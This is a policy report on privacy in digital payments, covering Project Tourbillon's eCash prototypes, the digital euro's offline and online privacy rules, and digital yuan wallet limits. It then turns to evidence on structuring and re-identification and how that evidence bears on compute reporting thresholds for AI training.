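The developers ran the prototypes in a cloud environment with one central bank, four fictional commercial banks and real mobile phones. They calibrated the load with anonymised retail payment data from the Swiss interbank settlement system. At first the system handled about 250 payments a second. After the developers rewrote code to run tasks in parallel, used more powerful machines and duplicated the central bank's servers, it reached 2,452 a second for eCash 1.0 and 2,269 for eCash 2.0. The central bank's average response time fell from around 40 seconds to about five milliseconds,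 and a complete payment took roughly one second, so the mix network slowed payments only a little.

The quantum-safe versions were much slower, processing 11 payments a second for eCash 1.0 and 20 for eCash 2.0, and a payment took more than five seconds. BIS says throughput fell by a factor of 200, which is about right for eCash 1.0, but the figures for eCash 2.0 give a factor of about 113. At 11 payments a second, a system running continuously at full capacity would process fewer than a million payments a day.

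These versions replaced RSA with a scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems are thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Alice sends a commitment, which fixes her coin's number without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof that she constructed the commitment correctly. The central bank signs the commitment. When Alice pays, she shows the coin's number and a second proof that she has a valid signature on a commitment to it. The scheme needs far more computation and memory than RSA, but the prototype was also slow because it could withdraw or spend only one coin at a time and could not rebalance a wallet.

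### Faster quantum-safe signatures since 2023

Cryptographers have since made quantum-safe blind signatures much more practical. *Improved Lattice Blind Signatures from Recycled Entropy* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2025) cites Tourbillon's call for further research and presents a lattice scheme. Its unoptimised code creates a signature in about 1.1 seconds and checks it in 91 milliseconds. Each signature is 41 kilobytes, compared with about a quarter of a kilobyte for a typical RSA signature.

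*Concretely Efficient Blind Signatures Based on VOLE-in-the-Head Proofs and the MAYO Trapdoor*, by Baum, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), went further by avoiding lattices altogether. Its scheme, PoMFRIT, relies on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. The signer's part takes about 6 milliseconds. One version produces a 10.4-kilobyte signature that takes 40 milliseconds to check, and another produces a 6.7-kilobyte signature that takes 91 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds a check, one processor core could verify 25 coins a second. Matching eCash 1.0's 2,452 payments a second, with two coins per payment, would take roughly 200 cores. This crude estimate ignores everything else a payment system does, but a central bank could easily afford that many cores.

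The smallest signatures have drawbacks. PoMFRIT's compact versions depend on a new assumption about MAYO, the underlying signature scheme, and Baum and colleagues say this assumption needs more scrutiny. Their more cautious versions produce signatures of 17 to 42 kilobytes. NIST, the US standards agency, is still evaluating MAYO, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). PQShield's *History*, a log of attacks on such schemes, lists one set of MAYO parameters as broken, though PoMFRIT uses a different set. In *Blinding Post-Quantum Hash-and-Sign Signatures*, Bouillaguet, Feneuil and colleagues (2025) describe signatures as small as 3.8 kilobytes, but Baum and colleagues report that producing one would take at least 37 seconds. Signing coins in batches would address Tourbillon's one-coin limit. Baldimtsi, Goyal and Yadav (2025)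 offer a way to do this in *Batched & Non-interactive Blind Signatures from Lattices*, with a final signature of 308 kilobytes.

An alternative to lattices is now more valuable. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, the structured lattices used in Tourbillon's quantum-safe scheme. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026), 21 independent cryptographers found no practical threat to the two official standards built on such lattices. The attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations against even the smallest standard keys. But Anthropic is now less confident that structured lattices will remain secure in the long run. RSA is not a safe alternative, since a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to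 break it.

### What a laboratory could not test

Payer anonymity depends on having many other payers to hide among, which a laboratory with four invented banks lacks. The speed tests show that the servers can handle the load, but not how many people would typically share a batch in the mix network or how often a bank could guess who had made a payment. The tests also did not involve criminals with money at stake. BIS calls its own threat analysis rudimentary and says a fuller one is needed.

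The prototypes also assume that payments go smoothly. A real currency would need rules for refunds to customers the shop cannot identify, and for people who lose a phone with coins on it. Offline payments would be harder still, because the central bank has to check every coin against a list before the shop can be sure it has been paid.

The system still needs a sustainable business model, which BIS leaves to future work. Commercial banks would have to check customers' identities, process the coins and, in eCash 2.0, help run the mix network, and they would no longer see where their customers shop. BIS now lists the project as concluded, and Ledger Insights reported that the Swiss National Bank was unlikely to issue a retail CBDC any time soon.

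## Privacy tiers in the digital euro legislation

Project Tourbillon could leave open whether payer anonymity was legal, but a law for a real currency has to state which existing duties apply to it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (28 June 2023) does this for the digital euro by treating offline and online payments differently. Offline payments would be about as private as cash, while online payments would follow the same privacy and anti-money-laundering rules as cards and bank transfers.

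The Commission drafts EU laws, but the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament have to agree on the final text. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2025) set out the governments' version in December 2025, and the European Parliament (2026) followed with a committee report in June. Both keep the division between offline and online payments but change the privacy protections for each.

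### Paying from one device to another

Suppose Alice wants to spend €100 offline. She asks her payment firm to load the money from her online digital euro account onto her phone or a payment card. The drafts call loading "funding" and unloading "defunding". The firm knows who Alice is and records the transfer.

She then buys bread for €4 by holding her phone near the baker's device. This moves €4 from her balance to the baker's, and the payment is final even if neither device has an internet connection. Parliament's version adds that no payment firm or central system may take part in the transfer. The baker holds the money on his own device and, unlike a shop in Tourbillon, does not have to return it to the central bank.

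A few days later Alice unloads the €30 she has left. Her firm can see that €70 has gone, but not where. It can't be sure she spent exactly €70, because a friend may have paid her €20 offline, which would mean she spent €90. The European Commission compares what the firm learns to what a bank learns when a customer withdraws banknotes from a cash machine. According to the Council of the European Union, firms therefore do not monitor offline payments, and an exception frees them from the usual duty to keep transaction records.

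Alice can pay this way even when she has signal. Under Parliament's text, users can choose between offline and online whenever they pay in person, and can set either as the default in their app. Offline payment is therefore a privacy option as well as a backup for power cuts. Many people never change a default, so whoever picks the app's initial setting will probably affect how much spending is private more than the users who care about it will.

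The ban on keeping transaction data applies to payment firms and central banks, but not to the baker's own sales records.

### The records of loading and unloading

Although firms cannot keep records of offline payments, they must keep records of money moving onto and off each device. Article 37 of the European Commission's draft lists four items, and the Council leaves the list unchanged:

- the amount loaded or unloaded
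- the identifier of the device
- the date and hour
- the numbers of the accounts that the money came from or went to

A payment firm must give these records on request to the Financial Intelligence Unit, the national body that analyses reports of suspicious transactions, and to other "competent authorities". In EU AML law, that term includes supervisors and the bodies that investigate or prosecute money laundering. Article 37 does not itself require a court order, though national procedures might.

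The records show how much money a person puts through the offline channel, but little about what it is for. An investigator could see that Alice loads €200 every morning and that the baker unloads €800 every evening, but would struggle to tell whether any of her money reached him. His device mixes the payments of all his customers, and he can spend some of the takings offline before he unloads the rest. Offline payments hide more than Tourbillon did, because not even the merchant's payment firm sees the sale.

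### Limits on offline money

The drafts partly make up for this by limiting the size of a single payment (a transaction limit) and the amount a device can store (a holding limit). Neither the Commission's draft nor the one from the Council of the European Union gives figures. The Commission would set them later through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under an existing law after a committee of national representatives votes. It would have to weigh the risk of money laundering against the usefulness of offline payments. The Commission's draft allowed it to ask the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority for an opinion, and the Council's would require it to ask.

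A holding limit restricts the balance on a device at any one time, but not the total that passes through it. If the limit were €300, Alice could load and spend €300 every day, or about €9,000 in a month. The ECB's vouchers would have stopped her when the monthly allowance ran out. The digital euro's holding limit would not stop her, but thirty loading records would show an investigator that she was using the offline channel heavily. Someone who is paid offline and spends the money offline leaves no loading records.

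A transaction limit has a different weakness, because Alice can pay several times. It works better combined with a holding limit. If both were €300, one full payment would fill Bob's empty device. To receive €30,000 from Alice, he would have to fill it a hundred times and empty it between payments, either by unloading, which creates a record each time, or by paying someone else nearby. A launderer could recruit people with more devices, but they would all have to meet. But the Council's text permits the Commission to set transaction limits, holding limits or both, so users might face only one of them.

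Many euro countries have their own limits on cash payments. The Council of the European Union would let a country request a lower limit on offline digital euro transactions if it can show with objective data that it needs one to fight money laundering. The lower limit would apply to the country's residents, and their payment firms would enforce it on their devices. A visitor from a country with a higher limit could therefore make a larger offline payment than a resident could in the same shop.

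Both the Council and Parliament would allow the Commission to raise the limits during a serious disruption to payments. The Commission would decide within 48 hours of a request, and each increase could last up to three months and be renewed. The Council also wants the ordinary limits to be high enough for people to buy necessities for at least 72 hours. This rule concerns blackouts more than privacy, but it partly addresses the complaint that vouchers would let an authority ration privacy at will, because the Commission could not easily justify a limit of €15, even under pressure after a terrorist attack. However, the Commission must weigh the 72-hour test against several other factors, including the risk of crime.

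### What payment firms and central banks see online

When Alice pays online, her payment firm checks that the instruction comes from her and passes it to a settlement system run by the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries). The payment is final when the system records that the money has moved. The firm knows Alice's name, her account and the amount. It has to monitor her payments, keep records and report anything suspicious, as it would for a bank transfer.

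The Council also applies the EU's version of the travel rule, which Tourbillon left unresolved, so online payments must carry information about both parties.

The drafts would replace sanctions screening of each payment with a check of all customers at least once a day. Banks commonly screen both parties to each transfer against lists of people whose assets they must freeze. The Council of the European Union notes that most of the resulting alerts are false, and that firms reject the flagged payments because they have no time to investigate when a payment takes seconds. Under the drafts, Alice's payment for a train ticket would not trigger a search for her name, because her firm would already have checked it.

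The Eurosystem works with pseudonyms. In the Council's version, a central bank generates a "digital euro access number" for each account. The central bank can use the number to identify the payment firm that holds the account, but only the firm can connect it to Alice. She keeps the number if she switches firms, which is convenient but could allow years of payments to build up under one identifier. The Council therefore requires the ECB to keep the list of access numbers separate from the component that settles payments. That component uses an alias for the user and references to the holdings that it debits and credits. The Council's list of permitted data does not specify whether the alias has to change between payments.

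Someone can identify the person behind a pseudonym without breaking into the payment firm's records. Suppose a central bank employee knows that a colleague spent €23.40 at 12:31. If only one payment matches, the employee has found the colleague's pseudonym and perhaps other payments made under it. The European Commission's draft required only that central banks could not "directly" identify users, which would not clearly prevent this. Parliament deleted the word "directly" and added that central banks must not be able to link users to specific transactions. To similar effect, the Council's text requires safeguards that central banks cannot lift, prohibits them from asking payment firms for identifying information, and requires protection against identification by cross-checking with other data.

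These safeguards are weaker than Tourbillon's blind signatures in one respect. Blinding left nobody with the information needed to recognise a coin. With the digital euro, the payment firm has the name and the Eurosystem has the pseudonymous record, so privacy depends on keeping the two apart. An investigator with legal authority can get the name from the firm without breaking any cryptography.

Under the Council's text, the two channels compare as follows:

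| Party | Offline payment | Online payment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's payment firm | Nothing about the payment; the four loading and unloading items | Alice's identity, the amount and information about the payee |
| Payee's payment firm | Nothing about the payment; the same four items for the payee's device | The payee's identity, the amount and information about Alice |
| Eurosystem | No record of the payment; device and authenticity data where it needs them for security | The amount under pseudonyms |
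| Financial Intelligence Unit | Loading and unloading records, on request | Reports of suspicious activity, and the firms' records where the law gives access |

Two shared services would add to the data held in central systems. A fraud detection service would assess online payments from all firms in real time, because a single firm may see too few payments to notice a pattern. The Council's list of data for this service includes an account identifier, the amount and the range of internet addresses from which the user's device connects. The second service, the "single access point", is a central list of user identifiers and holding limits. The digital euro needs an overall limit on what each person holds, mainly to prevent large outflows of bank deposits. Without a common check, Alice could exceed that limit by opening accounts at ten firms.

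Two EU data protection bodies criticised both services in a joint opinion in October 2023. They were the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions. According to the EDPB's press release, *Digital euro* (2023), they found the fraud service too vaguely defined and asked for proof that it is necessary. They also argued that storing the single access point's identifiers in several places would be technically feasible. The Council has since told central banks to consider decentralised storage "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to them.

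### Whether small online payments should escape tracing

The two bodies' most far-reaching recommendation concerned small online payments. They "strongly" recommended a privacy threshold, below which nobody would trace offline or online payments for AML purposes. They also wanted the digital euro's designers to build in technical measures from the start to make small online payments less attractive to criminals.

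Their general reasons were that payment systems should process only the personal data they need, and that people will not trust a digital currency without strong privacy. Equal treatment also supports their position. Under the split by channel, someone who buys medicine at a pharmacy counter can keep the purchase from her payment firm, but someone who is housebound and orders the same medicine online cannot, even though the amount is the same and the risk of money laundering is hardly greater.

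Under a threshold of this kind, Alice's firm would no longer search her small payments for signs of money laundering. It would still have to know that €20 had left her account, because otherwise it could not show her the correct balance. The fraud service might also still assess the payment. In the terms used so far, her small payments would remain confidential rather than become anonymous, unless the designers also found a way to hide them from the firm.

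In May 2024 the French delegation's *Non-paper on selective privacy for offline and online digital euro transactions* (2024) went to the Council's working party on the digital euro. It noted that finance ministers had wanted a high level of privacy alongside other aims such as preventing money laundering. The Council's mandate of December 2025 nevertheless has no threshold for online payments in its chapters on privacy and money laundering.

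The Council of the European Union argues that online money could carry a greater risk of money laundering than cash because it is as easy to spend but has no bulk to make it hard to move over long distances. Moving a million euros in cash means carrying 20,000 €50 notes, while an online transfer of the same sum crosses the continent in seconds. The European Commission also wanted online digital euro payments to follow the same rules as private electronic payments, and ruled out full anonymity.

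The argument from bulk is strong for a million euros but weak for a payment of €30, which is easy to carry in cash. It applies to small payments only if criminals can combine them. They probably could online, where software could automatically send a thousand payments of €50 to accomplices in other countries. Offline, people would have to meet and hold their devices together to make the same payments. A per-payment threshold would therefore be much riskier online than offline.

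A monthly cap on each person's total untraced payments, like the one the vouchers set, would reduce this risk. The digital euro already has to check for double enrolment to enforce its holding limits. The Council's stated reasons concern online payments in general and do not explain why a small personal allowance would be too dangerous.

As a more modest concession, the Council asks the Anti-Money Laundering Authority to identify simplified checks for low-risk customers and transactions, and to prioritize rules on opening digital euro accounts. This could make it easier to open an account, but it would not stop the firm from monitoring what the customer buys afterwards.

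Pitz (2026), in *Das sind die strittigen Fragen beim Digitalen Euro*, reported in April that Martin Schirdewan, an MEP from the Left group, wanted a threshold that would give smaller online payments the highest possible anonymity, much as cash does. Members across the political spectrum had proposed similar amendments. In the report that the committee then adopted, the recital on other applicable laws mentions an adjusted AML framework for offline payments only. Article 34 allows payment firms to process personal data to combat money laundering and sets no minimum amount. These provisions do not support a general exemption for small online payments, although on their own they do not rule out special treatment elsewhere in the law.

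### From the committee vote to the 2027 pilot

According to Pitz, Fernando Navarrete, the conservative member responsible for the law in Parliament, first proposed that the ECB could launch the online version only if no private payment system covered Europe by then. Banks, which feared losing deposits and payment income, welcomed the proposal. If a private system had appeared in time, the digital euro would have launched with only its offline version, the most private one. The members negotiating the text dropped the condition in spring 2026.

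Because the voucher system and Tourbillon were prototypes, their builders could choose a privacy rule and test whether the software followed it. Legislators have had to negotiate the digital euro's privacy rules amid disputes over bank profits, Europe's dependence on American card companies and the limits that each country sets on cash. The offline channel kept its exemption from monitoring in both the Commission's and the Council's texts. The Council's version does not extend similar treatment to small online payments, although the EU's own data protection bodies had asked for it.

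Parliament's economic affairs committee approved its text on 23 June 2026 by 43 votes to 14, with one abstention (European Parliament, *Digital euro*, 2026). The full Parliament then voted 416 to 169, with 22 abstentions, to open negotiations with the Council, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Establishment of the digital euro*, which draws on Parliament's roll-call data. A European Parliament press release (2026) dates the adopted texts to 9 July. Every Socialist and Green member who took part voted in favour, and the two groups furthest to the right voted unanimously against. Members were deciding whether to open talks on the whole law, so the result does not measure support for any particular privacy rule.

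The talks were still under way in November. Euronews' *ECB says Lagarde's exit will not delay the digital euro* (2026) reported a pledge in Brussels to agree on the law by the end of the year. On 3 December, The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) still described the legislation as a draft.

That article covers the ECB's *Digital euro progress report* (2026), published the day before. The ECB plans to begin piloting a "beta digital euro" in the second half of 2027. It should work much like the version in the draft law but will not be legal tender. Thirty-six payment firms will take part, along with merchants in shops, online and on mobile devices. The users will be staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks.

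Parliament wants the ECB to run a pilot before it issues any digital euros, with volunteers who represent the population, including elderly people and those who rely heavily on cash. It also wants a public report on any problems found, including privacy problems. The 2027 pilot could be a first step towards that, but its users will be central bank employees, who are a convenient group to start with but an unusual one. They are unlikely to launder money through a system that their employer runs, and they may feel less free than other people to make embarrassing purchases with it. The pilot should show whether payments work and whether people understand the choice between offline and online. It will be a poor guide to how much ordinary users value the private channel, or how criminals would exploit it.

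### The security of offline devices

The offline channel also depends on hardware that central banks do not control. The online settlement system can reject a payment if the money has already gone to someone else, but offline the two devices have to prevent double spending themselves. They usually do this with a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that stores the balance. The drafts would require phone manufacturers to give digital euro apps access to the necessary hardware on fair terms. If a criminal broke into a secure element and copied the money on it, the forged payments would pass between devices without any central record.

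Parliament wants double spending and counterfeiting of offline digital euros to be no more common than counterfeiting of cash, and asks for special attention to these risks in the pilot. A holding limit would help a little. The forger's device might not enforce it, but recipients' devices still would, so the forger could pass only a small sum to each recipient before that person had to spend or unload it.

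The Council of the European Union makes an exception to offline privacy for detecting forgeries, which may require some information about the devices involved. Payment firms may process personal data about the use of the offline app where this is strictly necessary for the integrity and security of offline money. Central banks may process device numbers to analyse counterfeits. A device number does not reveal the owner's name to the central bank, but the owner's payment firm lists the same number next to their account in its loading records. The exception will affect few people if forgeries are rare, but if they become common, central banks will have good reason to examine many more devices, most of which will belong to people who received forged money without knowing it.

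## What limits already in force show about evasion and re-identification

The digital euro's limits have no figures yet, but people in China have used digital yuan wallets with fixed limits for several years. Users who prove less about who they are can hold and spend less. China Construction Bank's *关于数字人民币对公钱包业务简介* (2022), an introduction for business customers, describes the principle as anonymity for small payments and lawful traceability for large ones. Chinese officials call this "controllable anonymity".

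### The digital yuan's wallet classes

The digital yuan has four classes of personal wallet, and class 4 requires the least identification. Mu Changchun, then head of the central bank's digital currency institute, explained the classes at a Shanghai forum in June 2021, as the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported. Anyone can open a class 4 wallet with just a mobile number. To buy something for more than 2,000 yuan (a little under $300), the user can upgrade the wallet to class 2 by uploading an identity document and linking a bank account.

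Hong Kong residents can open a similar wallet with a local mobile number. *e-CNY*, a guide from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, lists the limits that apply there.

| Wallet | Maximum balance (yuan) | Per payment | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 4, mobile number only | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Not in Mu's list |
| Class 2, identity document and bank account | 500,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | Not in Mu's list |
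| Hong Kong personal wallet | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The annual limit in Hong Kong is much tighter than the daily one, since ten days of spending at the daily limit would use it up. It therefore works like the European Central Bank's voucher allowance, but over a longer period.

In *中国人民银行上海市分行对市政协十四届二次会议第0589号提案的答复* (2024), the People's Bank of China Shanghai Branch replies to a member of the city's political advisory body who wanted stricter conditions for opening anonymous wallets. The branch confirms the wallets' payment limits and says users can't reset them by closing a wallet and opening another. If the same person returns to the same operator with the same phone number or identity document, payments from the old wallet count towards the new wallet's limits. Operators also restrict the use of virtual phone numbers. These rules rely on phone numbers where other designs rely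 on identity checks, so the cap on each person is only as strong as the controls on getting a second number.

At the start of 2026, China moved the digital yuan from a cash-like instrument towards digital deposit money (Xinhua, *China to enhance digital yuan management with deposit features starting 2026*, 2025). Ke (2026) explains in *法偿性存款* that the balance in a bank's wallet is now a claim on that bank and no longer on the central bank. By the usual definition it is no longer a CBDC, although Ke argues that it should still count as legal tender. The four wallet classes and their different limits remain.

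The reform also put anonymous wallets at a financial disadvantage. Banks now pay interest on real-name wallets at their own deposit rates, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Banks to Start Paying Interest on Digital Yuan From 2026* (2025), but Ke notes that anonymous wallets earn nothing. At a rate of 0.1%, the holder of a full anonymous wallet would forgo only 10 yuan a year. Deposit insurance could matter more. Ke argues that it should cover anonymous wallets too, but in practice the insurer has needed a depositor's real identity before paying out.

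The limits may rise in Hong Kong. Caixin's *Hong Kong, Mainland Regulators Weigh Digital Yuan Wallet Upgrades* (2026) reported in March 2026 that regulators were discussing higher limits. Users had opened about 80,000 wallets with Hong Kong phone numbers by then. Days later, an executive at the largest operator outside the mainland said there was no timetable, according to Caixin's *BOC Hong Kong Pushes Digital Yuan Wallet Upgrade After Policy Shift* (2026).

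### What "anonymous" means with a phone number

Ke writes that a bank cannot directly identify the owner of an anonymous wallet, but that the telecoms operator can. The People's Bank of China Shanghai Branch says that when an anonymous wallet is linked to a suspected crime, judicial authorities can lawfully obtain the owner's real name from the operator and trace them. The wallet is therefore pseudonymous to the bank but identifiable to the state.

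This is conditional unmasking without cryptography, since the "sealed" identity is an ordinary customer record at another company. It is cheap and needs no new technology, but a request to a phone company need not leave the detectable trace that decryption leaves in some encrypted designs. The separation may also weaken, because the Shanghai branch says the police can already have operators look up and freeze suspect wallets, and it expects the operators, police and phone companies to build a system for sharing information about risks.

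Besides limiting amounts, the rules restrict where money can go. Users cannot move the balance of an anonymous wallet back to a bank account, and Hong Kong wallets cannot send money to another person. Someone who receives criminal proceeds in such a wallet can spend them in shops but would struggle to turn them into savings.

EU law restricts prepaid products in much the same way. Minto and colleagues explain that under the 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, supervisors may exempt low-risk products from some or all customer checks. A product qualifies only if it can hold no more than €150, cannot be reloaded, works only with the issuer or a network of providers, has no link to a payment account, and cannot be exchanged for cash or cryptoassets. The issuer must still watch for suspicious activity. Both sets of rules treat a small sum as low-risk only if the holder cannot easily combine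 it with others.

### Splitting cash deposits in the United States

Under a 1970 US law, banks must report cash transactions above a published limit of $10,000. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) describes how criminals were splitting large sums into smaller deposits by the mid-1980s, and how Congress made it a crime in 1986 to do so to avoid a report.

The cash-reporting limit applies to a customer's total for one day. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)*, guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, gives the example of someone who deposits $9,900 on each of several days. The bank does not have to add these deposits together for a cash report, but it should report the pattern as suspicious if the customer seems to be avoiding the limit and the amounts meet the separate threshold for suspicious activity reports. Bank staff have to use judgement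 to spot this kind of avoidance. They can do so because they know which deposits belong to which customer, so a system that completely hid who made small payments would lose this check.

A fixed reporting threshold also falls in real value as prices rise. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The same sum would be worth more than $70,000 today. Banks and other firms filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, or roughly 46,000 a day. GAO suggests adjusting the threshold to reduce the number of reports that nobody uses. Some firms also found the rules on adding up related transactions unclear, and some police agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people did not help them.

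### A test for smurfing at a Danish bank

The history shows that people split deposits, but not how common the practice is. Jensen and his co-authors offer a way to estimate this from a bank's records. If many customers keep payments just under a limit, the records should contain more payments just below it than expected, and fewer just above, a pattern economists call bunching.

To measure it, Jensen and colleagues group payments into bands by size and fit a smooth curve to the bands where they expect no smurfing. The curve gives an estimate of how many payments the bands near the limit would contain if nobody were avoiding it. They then add the excess below the limit to the shortfall above it:

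*bunching = (observed share below − expected share below) + (expected share above − observed share above)*

Suppose the curve predicts 9% of payments in the band just below the limit and 7% in the band just above. If the actual shares are 9.6% and 6.5%, the result is the excess below the limit plus the shortfall above it, or 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 percentage points. The researchers repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data to see whether the result could be due to chance.

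The first trials of the method used simulated data. When 0.5% of the payments were split, all three versions of the test detected it. When 0.1% were split, no version detected it in a set of 50,000 payments, but two did in a set of 250,000.

They then applied it to 2019 data from Spar Nord, a bank with about 440,000 clients where Jensen also worked. Neither of the two transaction types, with about 50,000 and 250,000 records, showed evidence of smurfing. In the larger set, the estimates ranged from −0.46 to 0.12 percentage points, and none was clearly above zero.

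The result for the smaller set is less convincing. Its estimates were −0.97 and −3.22 points, so there were fewer payments just below the limit than the curve predicted, more above it, or both. Smurfing would raise the estimates, so the curve probably fits these payments badly. In the simulations, splitting 0.5% of payments moved the estimate by only about one point, and an error of three points could easily hide that.

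More importantly, the banks in this study kept secret the limits they used to decide which payments staff should examine. Jensen and colleagues wanted to know whether criminals had discovered those limits. The lack of bunching suggests that they had not, at least in the larger set, but it is weak evidence of how people respond to a published limit such as $10,000.

Keeping the limit secret to prevent structuring fits badly with tiered anonymity, because people need to know before they pay whether a payment will be private. If software enforced the limit, a criminal could also discover it by trying increasingly large amounts until one triggered a check. A system could publish the privacy limit and keep separate secret rules for spotting suspicious patterns, but somebody would then have to see the private payments.

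### Whether crime moves to the least monitored channel

Besides splitting, people can respond to a limit by moving to a less closely monitored kind of money, which is called the waterbed effect. Minto and colleagues point to a gap in EU law that could encourage this. The law caps cash payments at €10,000 but doesn't cap payments between self-hosted crypto wallets, which users control without going through a firm. Someone making a large illicit payment therefore has a reason to switch from cash to crypto.

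One of their remedies is a common transaction limit for all money that works without an intermediary, though they admit it would be hard to enforce for self-hosted crypto and even harder for cash. Another is to monitor the points where such money enters or leaves a regulated firm, as the digital euro drafts do with loading and unloading.

The argument is plausible, but Minto and colleagues present it as a framework and leave empirical testing to future research. They expect difficulties with the data. If criminals move to a channel that nobody monitors, the official figures will show less crime, just as they would if the limit had worked. It is also not always clear which channel has the least monitoring. Minto and colleagues mention Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch handled more than €200 billion in suspicious transactions even though it had the usual duties to check customers.

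The pandemic provides some evidence of displacement. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a study on the website of a Bahamian anti-money-laundering conference, uses ten years of suspicious activity reports filed with FinCEN. When many cash-heavy businesses closed in spring 2020, banks and money transfer firms began to see a statistically significant rise in structuring. The study attributes the rise to criminals who had been mixing illegal cash with those businesses' takings. After the closures, the criminals no longer had a plausible reason for large cash deposits, so they made more deposits below $10,000.

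The reports record what bank staff found suspicious, and much else changed in 2020, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. If the explanation is right, criminals moved to a channel where banks were more likely to notice them, presumably because it was the best one left. That would complicate the waterbed picture, because it means closing one route can help investigators even when crime moves elsewhere, provided they can observe the next-best route.

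### Identifying shoppers from card records

Evasion makes a privacy tier less useful to the authorities, while re-identification makes it less useful to honest people, who may be identified from records without names. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) is the best-known evidence of re-identification.

Researchers obtained three months of card transactions by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in one developed country. The data listed the day, shop and price of each purchase, grouped by customer, without names or account numbers. The researchers drew a few purchases at random from one person's record and counted how many people in the data had made all of them. If only one person had, they counted that person as re-identified.

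For example, a man called Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one record contains both visits, it must be Scott's, and anyone who knows about those visits can look up everything else he bought. Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing roughly what each purchase cost raised the risk of re-identification by 22% on average.

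Making the data less precise gave only limited protection against re-identification. The researchers replaced each day with a 15-day window, each shop with a group of 350 nearby shops and each price with a broad range. Four purchases were then enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but ten were enough to single out more than 80%. Women were somewhat easier to identify than men, and people with high incomes were easier to identify than those with low incomes. Of the factors the researchers examined, how people divided their time among shops best distinguished these groups, but the researchers did not test whether it caused the differences in how easily people could be identified.

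"Re-identified" here means that a customer's record was singled out in the data, not that the researchers put a name to it. An attacker would still have to learn about four of Scott's purchases, from receipts or social media posts for example, and be sure that he was in the data. A record that is unique among 1.1 million customers might also have a double elsewhere in the country. *Unique in the shopping mall* prompted a published comment, and de Montjoye and his co-authors wrote a response to it and another response on how to assess threats from data intruders. The objections affect how often an attack would succeed in practice, but it is still unsafe to assume that deleting names makes a payment record anonymous.

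In tiered payment systems, the risk of re-identification comes from the number of linked transactions, and limiting their size does not reduce it. Someone who uses an anonymous digital yuan wallet for lunch and bus fares creates dozens of small records under one identifier, and the bank might recognise the owner from a few of them without asking the phone company. The best protection is to prevent the payments from being linked, for example by changing the user's pseudonym each time, as Tourbillon's coins do in effect. Linking also works against structuring. If a launderer splits one payment into twenty and the system links them, they form a more distinctive pattern than the single payment would have.

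### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

This evidence suggests that a published threshold needs a rule for adding up related activity and someone who can tell which activity belongs to the same party. The American, mainland Chinese and Hong Kong limits all have such a rule. The same should hold for computing, because these needs come with any threshold. A computing threshold would also need regular review. Inflation has gradually brought more ordinary cash deposits above $10,000, and as chips get cheaper, more ordinary training runs would cross a fixed number of FLOP.

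It is much harder to predict how often developers would try to stay below a reporting threshold. In some ways they resemble taxpayers more than launderers. Economists first studied bunching among people who keep their reported income just below the point where a tax rate changes, and have since studied it in areas such as fuel economy rules. A company that planned a training run at 95% of a reporting threshold would also break no law. A ban on structuring would apply only if the authorities could show that the company had split a larger run to avoid reporting, and the company could often give an engineering reason for its choice.

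A regulator could not rely on the Danish method to find such companies either. The test missed a small amount of smurfing among 50,000 payments, and only a handful of firms train the largest models. Their runs would be too few to form a smooth curve for comparison, so the regulator would have to examine those near the threshold one by one. Evidence from cash also cannot establish how easy it would be to evade a limit on training runs, because eleven deposits of $9,900 are worth as much as one of $108,900, whereas compute bought in pieces from several providers may not add up to one good training run.

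The waterbed argument suggests that a rule for rented chips would push some developers to use their own chips or rent chips abroad, but none of the payment studies provides a way to estimate how many.

The card study's figure of 90% does not carry over to computing, because it depends on the data and the number of people in it. The risk of re-identification is probably higher for the largest developers, because there are so few of them. Small users are far more numerous, but a log of when each customer's jobs started, how long they ran and how many chips they used could be as distinctive as a shopping record. None of these studies measured that, and until someone does, it would be safer for cloud providers to keep small users' detailed logs to themselves than to send them to a regulator with the names removed.

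## Compute reporting rules and what cloud providers can measure

Payment law gives most reporting duties to banks. As of December 2026, the rules for large AI training runs give most of them to developers, who have to tell the authorities about their own models. The cloud companies that rent out the chips have few such duties, but they could check developers' reports because they bill customers for every hour of chip time. The check's usefulness depends on how accurately they can convert chip-hours into FLOP and whether they can distinguish training a model from running one.

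### The EU's two-week deadline

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If training such a model takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models and poses a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model crosses the line or the developer learns that it will. (The Act calls the developer a "provider". Here, a provider is always a company that supplies computing.)

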